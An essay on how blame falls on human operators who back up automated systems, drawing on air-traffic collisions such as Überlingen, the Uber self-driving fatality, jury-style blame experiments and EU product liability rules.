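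The operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, so criticizing them was not necessarily unfair. A person is a moral crumple zone only if they receive more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. Elish's idea would be weaker if operators with little control usually escaped blame and companies with more control did not.

Elish describes how the press blamed the computer when a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

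Elish chose cases to illustrate the concept, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Mid-air collisions are a somewhat better test because investigators establish in detail who controlled what, and courts often then judge the same people. However, the famous collisions are not a random sample either.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. The Tupolev had been flying west with 69 people, including more than 40 schoolchildren, and the Boeing had been flying north with two pilots, both at 36,000 feet. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic provider, was controlling both aircraft from Zurich.

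Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the night in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. The other did both jobs and some of the supervisor's. He had to move between two workstations with separate radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen was on one frequency and the two jets were on the other.

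Technicians were changing the system's sector boundaries that night. Their work disabled the visual version of the short-term conflict alert, and nothing on the display showed this. It also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup telephone had a fault, so the controller could not call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, and trying to do so drew his attention away from the two jets in the last five minutes. He and his colleague were required to read the written instructions for the work and had not, but the instructions did not explain how the work would affect their equipment.

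Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the conflict and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but could not reach the responsible controller. They did not warn the aircraft on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate with that controller first.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | Karlsruhe's conflict alert activates |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
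| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert goes to the Zurich control room, where nobody hears it |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |

The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, although the copilot twice questioned the descent. Their airline's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS, and each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. The controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if the Tupolev had climbed. The controller could not see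 the TCAS instructions on his display, and he turned back to the Airbus once he saw the Tupolev descending.

By law, the BFU does not assign blame. It named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also named systemic causes, including contradictory rules about TCAS and Skyguide's failure to keep its workstations staffed at night.

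News reports on these findings differed in emphasis. The headline of Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* named only front-line staff, whereas FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party. The Taipei Times (2004) wrote that the controller had missed "a key warning on his radar screen", but the visual alert had been disabled, so the newspaper wrongly reported a system problem as a personal oversight.

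In February 2004, a man whose wife, son and daughter had died in the collision stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death outside his home. The BFU published its report nearly three months later.

In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. It gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth employee. A German court had ruled in 2006 that the German state was liable to the Tupolev's airline, because Germany had never validly handed control of that airspace to Skyguide. Legal blame therefore reached the organisations, which counts against a simple version of Elish's idea. But prosecutors could not charge Nielsen, so the trial does not show whether a court would have convicted him.

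### Brazil, 2006, and Zagreb, 1976

On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 of the Brazilian airline Gol collided with a business jet over the Amazon at 37,000 feet. All 154 people on the Boeing died, while the business jet landed with its seven occupants alive. The jet's flight plan called for a descent to 36,000 feet at Brasília, but its crew believed they were cleared to fly at 37,000 feet all the way, and no controller told them to descend.

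The controllers' display showed each aircraft's actual height next to its cleared height. When the jet passed Brasília, the software changed the cleared height to 36,000 feet to match the flight plan, although nobody had given that clearance. A few minutes later, the jet's transponder stopped transmitting, so the controllers lost their reliable reading of its height and TCAS could no longer protect either aircraft. One controller then told his replacement that the jet was at 36,000 feet. The collision happened about an hour after the jet passed Brasília.

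The display automatically showed false information and gave no sign that it was wrong. But the controllers had some chances to notice the problem. The two heights disagreed on the screen for several minutes, and the loss of the transponder signal should have prompted them to act. They deserved some of the blame, and the question is whether they received too much.

In 2010, a military court sentenced one controller to 14 months in prison and acquitted four others. The following year, a civilian court convicted another controller and the business jet's two pilots. None of those convicted had designed or approved the display.

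Controllers' associations best remember an older case. In September 1976, a British airliner and a Yugoslav one collided over Zagreb, killing 176 people. Gradimir Tasić was controlling the upper sector alone because his colleague had left to look for a replacement who was late. Prosecutors charged several of the centre's staff, but the court convicted only Tasić and sentenced him to seven years in prison. Controllers in other countries campaigned for him, and he was released after a little over two years.

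In both Zagreb and Zurich, understaffing left one controller doing the work of two. The court in the Zagreb case punished only the controller, while the court in the Zurich case punished managers, so similar failures can lead to very different verdicts. Accident investigators seem more consistent in looking beyond front-line staff, as the NTSB did after the 2025 Washington collision.

All these controllers were separating the traffic themselves and had more control over the outcome than a human fallback would have. If courts and newspapers judged a fallback by the same standard, blaming the fallback would be harder to justify.

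### The Uber safety driver

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch it and take over in an emergency. According to Elish's account of the investigation, the software did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Video released within days showed Vasquez looking down just before the impact. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault.

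A year later, Uber no longer faced criminal liability but its safety driver, Vasquez, still did, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The outcome fits Elish's idea, because Uber and Vasquez both contributed to the death but only Vasquez received a criminal penalty. Vasquez still had considerable control. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and a driver watching the road could probably have braked in time. But Uber had given one person the job of watching alone for rare failures, which people do badly, and the NTSB criticised the company for not guarding against complacency.

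### How people assign fault in experiments

Verdicts depend on local law, the evidence and the prosecutor, but experimenters can hold the accident constant and change only who or what was in control.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 30 American adults eligible for jury service to read 16 accounts of car crashes. In each, an AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. The accounts varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handover the crash happened. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault. The average rating was 12.5. Other groups rated the driver against the AI's developers, with an average of 12.5, or against the company that made it, with an average of 15.4.

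Avery calls this tendency to fault the person who receives a handover "fumble bias". The car results alone don't establish that it is a bias. In some of the accounts, the driver had been at the wheel for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver was reasonable. The car results also included no comparison with a handover from one human to another.

A second experiment, with 130 participants, included that comparison. A judge followed advice to set bail at $40,000 when $5,000 would have been more usual, and auditors later suspected racial bias. The advice came from an AI for half the participants and from a human expert for the rest. Participants blamed the judge more when the advice came from the AI. On a scale where 0 put all the fault on the judge, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, and the latter did not differ significantly from equal fault.

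This nine-point difference is better evidence of bias than the much more dramatic car results. Avery suggests that people hesitate to blame something they consider incapable of moral wrongdoing. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge.

Avery then told some participants about research on how handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. They averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for those who weren't told. The text said plainly that such handovers set people up to fail, so some participants may just have given the answer it implied. Still, the result suggests that an expert witness could make a difference in court.

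Awad and Levine (2020) ran five studies of hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car in the first study had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. When only the second driver made a mistake, by steering into the pedestrian, that driver got most of the blame whether human or machine. When the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, people blamed humans more than machines:

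| Study | Participants | Extra blame on humans, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one or five pedestrians | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Similar articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The scores in the first three studies combine blame with causal responsibility. In the second study, the machine made the same mistake in both cases, but it scored 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise it, as Elish's idea would predict.

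The size of the effect is much less certain. In the representative sample it was 2.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3. An effect of that size is too small to decide many cases by itself, though court proceedings or news coverage could amplify it. All the participants also knew the crashes were hypothetical.

People do not always judge machines more leniently than humans. Peng Liu and Yong Du reported in 2022 that participants judged a crash caused by a car's automation more harshly than an equivalent crash caused by its human driver. Awad and Levine had earlier found no reliable difference when only one driver was at fault. The leniency towards machines seems to arise mainly when a person could also have prevented the harm, and a human fallback is always in that position, at least nominally.

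### How blame affects safety

Misplaced blame is unfair to operators, and it can leave the system as dangerous as before. Suppose a company could spend €3 million on a redesign that would prevent accidents with an expected cost of €10 million. If the company has to pay for all the harm, the redesign is worthwhile. If 80 percent of the cost falls on the operators and their employer, the redesign saves the company only €2 million, so it has a financial reason not to make the change.

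Something similar happened with ordinary cars. Awad and Levine recount that before the 1960s, American manufacturers were largely free of liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed drivers for crashes. Manufacturers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect people in a crash.

Fear of punishment also discourages staff from reporting mistakes and near misses. A controller who barely recovers from a software failure has information that could prevent the next one, but reporting it may mean admitting that they noticed late. In 2001 a Danish law required controllers to report and protected them from punishment when they did. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase cannot all be due to the protection, because the law also made reporting compulsory, but it shows how much had been going unreported.

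Blame may affect whether a person steps in. Awad and Levine worry that people could learn not to correct a machine's error so that the machine will take the blame. Their first study implies a blame score of about 85 out of 100 for a human supervisor who wrongly intervenes and about 76 for one who wrongly fails to. A controller who was unsure about the software's plan would have a slight personal incentive to wait, even though waiting leaves less time to prevent a collision.

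### The case for a named responsible person

Elish rightly accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Software cannot, for example, apologise, explain itself to a bereaved family or lose its licence. Also, if no particular person has to answer for an outcome, everyone may assume that somebody else is watching.

The Überlingen collision gives this argument some support. Besides the technicians, three of the controller's colleagues were in the control room that night, one of them a manager sent to support him. The controller did not know what their tasks were. If one of them had been clearly responsible for telling him which equipment was out of service, he might have known that his visual alert was off.

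Accountability can also make people check automation more carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors from automation bias than people who were not accountable in these ways. It would be a mistake to protect overseers from blame so completely that this benefit disappeared.

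But accountability helps only with things that effort can change. It can make a controller look at the radar display more often, but it can't give them more time or restore skills they haven't used for years. It doesn't guarantee attention either, as the Uber crash showed. Having to explain a decision to colleagues is also much milder than a prison sentence, so the experiment is not evidence for criminal punishment.

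If naming a responsible person makes that person more careful, organisations should name whoever decides on staffing, practice time and the number of aircraft in a sector, as well as the operator. At Skyguide, for example, managers had allowed one controller to work alone at night. People who make these decisions have days or months to think, so accountability is more likely to improve their decisions than the operator's.

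### Just culture and its limits

Aviation's main answer to the problem of blame is "just culture". Under the EU's 2014 law on reporting aviation incidents, this means that organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but do not have to tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. This makes it safer for staff to admit ordinary mistakes.

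Its weakness is that a prosecutor or judge may draw the line in a different place from an airline or a control centre. The law restricts what employers and authorities may do with incident reports, but national criminal law still applies. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld a controller's conviction over a 2013 incident in which two airliners came too close and nobody was hurt. Controllers who hear of such a case may decide that reporting is still risky, whatever their employer has promised.

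The controllers' federation IFATCA wants the law to define controllers' responsibilities clearly when they work with automated systems. It also argues that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. This position serves its members' interests but is reasonable, because it ties liability to what the person could have known. It would have helped the Brazilian controllers only partly, because they had some signs that the displayed height was wrong.

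The phrase "experience and training" also needs careful interpretation when controllers serve as a fallback. If a just-culture rule judges controllers by the experience they actually have, it protects them from punishment for being out of practice after years of monitoring. The organisation that gave them no practice should then be accountable for that lack of practice.

### Who pays after an AI failure

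In European civil law, the new Product Liability Directive may do more to keep the operator from being blamed. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease problems of evidence in AI lawsuits, but withdrew it in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

Under the product directive, which covers software, an injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

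Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage. A passenger injured because separation software missed a conflict could therefore claim full compensation from the software's manufacturer, even if a controller should have caught the error. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of the money from the control centre. A driver injured in their own partly automated car has less protection, because a court can reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

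The directive has other gaps. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not the harm to a job applicant whom an AI wrongly ranks last. It does not stop a prosecutor from charging the operator. It applies only to products that reach the market after the new rules take effect, so older systems stay under the previous law.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, considers a contractual remedy. A provider that promises a working human fallback could pledge to pay the client if it fails. To compensate the client fully on average, the pledge has to be at least

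loss ÷ probability that the client can prove the failure.

If the loss is €1 million and the client can prove half of all failures, the pledge must be €2 million. Failures become harder to prove when the AI that checks the work shares a base model with the AI that produced it, because both may make the same mistake. If the client could prove only 40 percent of failures, the pledge would have to rise to €2.5 million.

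A provider that knew its overseers could not cope would be reluctant to make such a pledge, so clients would learn something from the offer that they could not learn from a training certificate. But the provider may not have the money, and courts in some countries will not enforce payments far above the actual loss. Bauer knows of no court that has allowed larger payments on the grounds that they help maintain human skill. A contract between a software company and a control centre would also not directly help passengers.

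Courts could judge overseers more fairly if they knew how other people performed in the same role, which the planted-failure trials proposed for the AI Act would measure. If 20 of 59 comparable controllers had missed the same kind of failure in a trial, a court could hardly treat one more miss as exceptional carelessness. It could instead ask why the provider and the control centre had relied on a fallback they knew would fail about a third of the time. If all 59 had succeeded in equally heavy traffic, the controller's miss would be harder to excuse.
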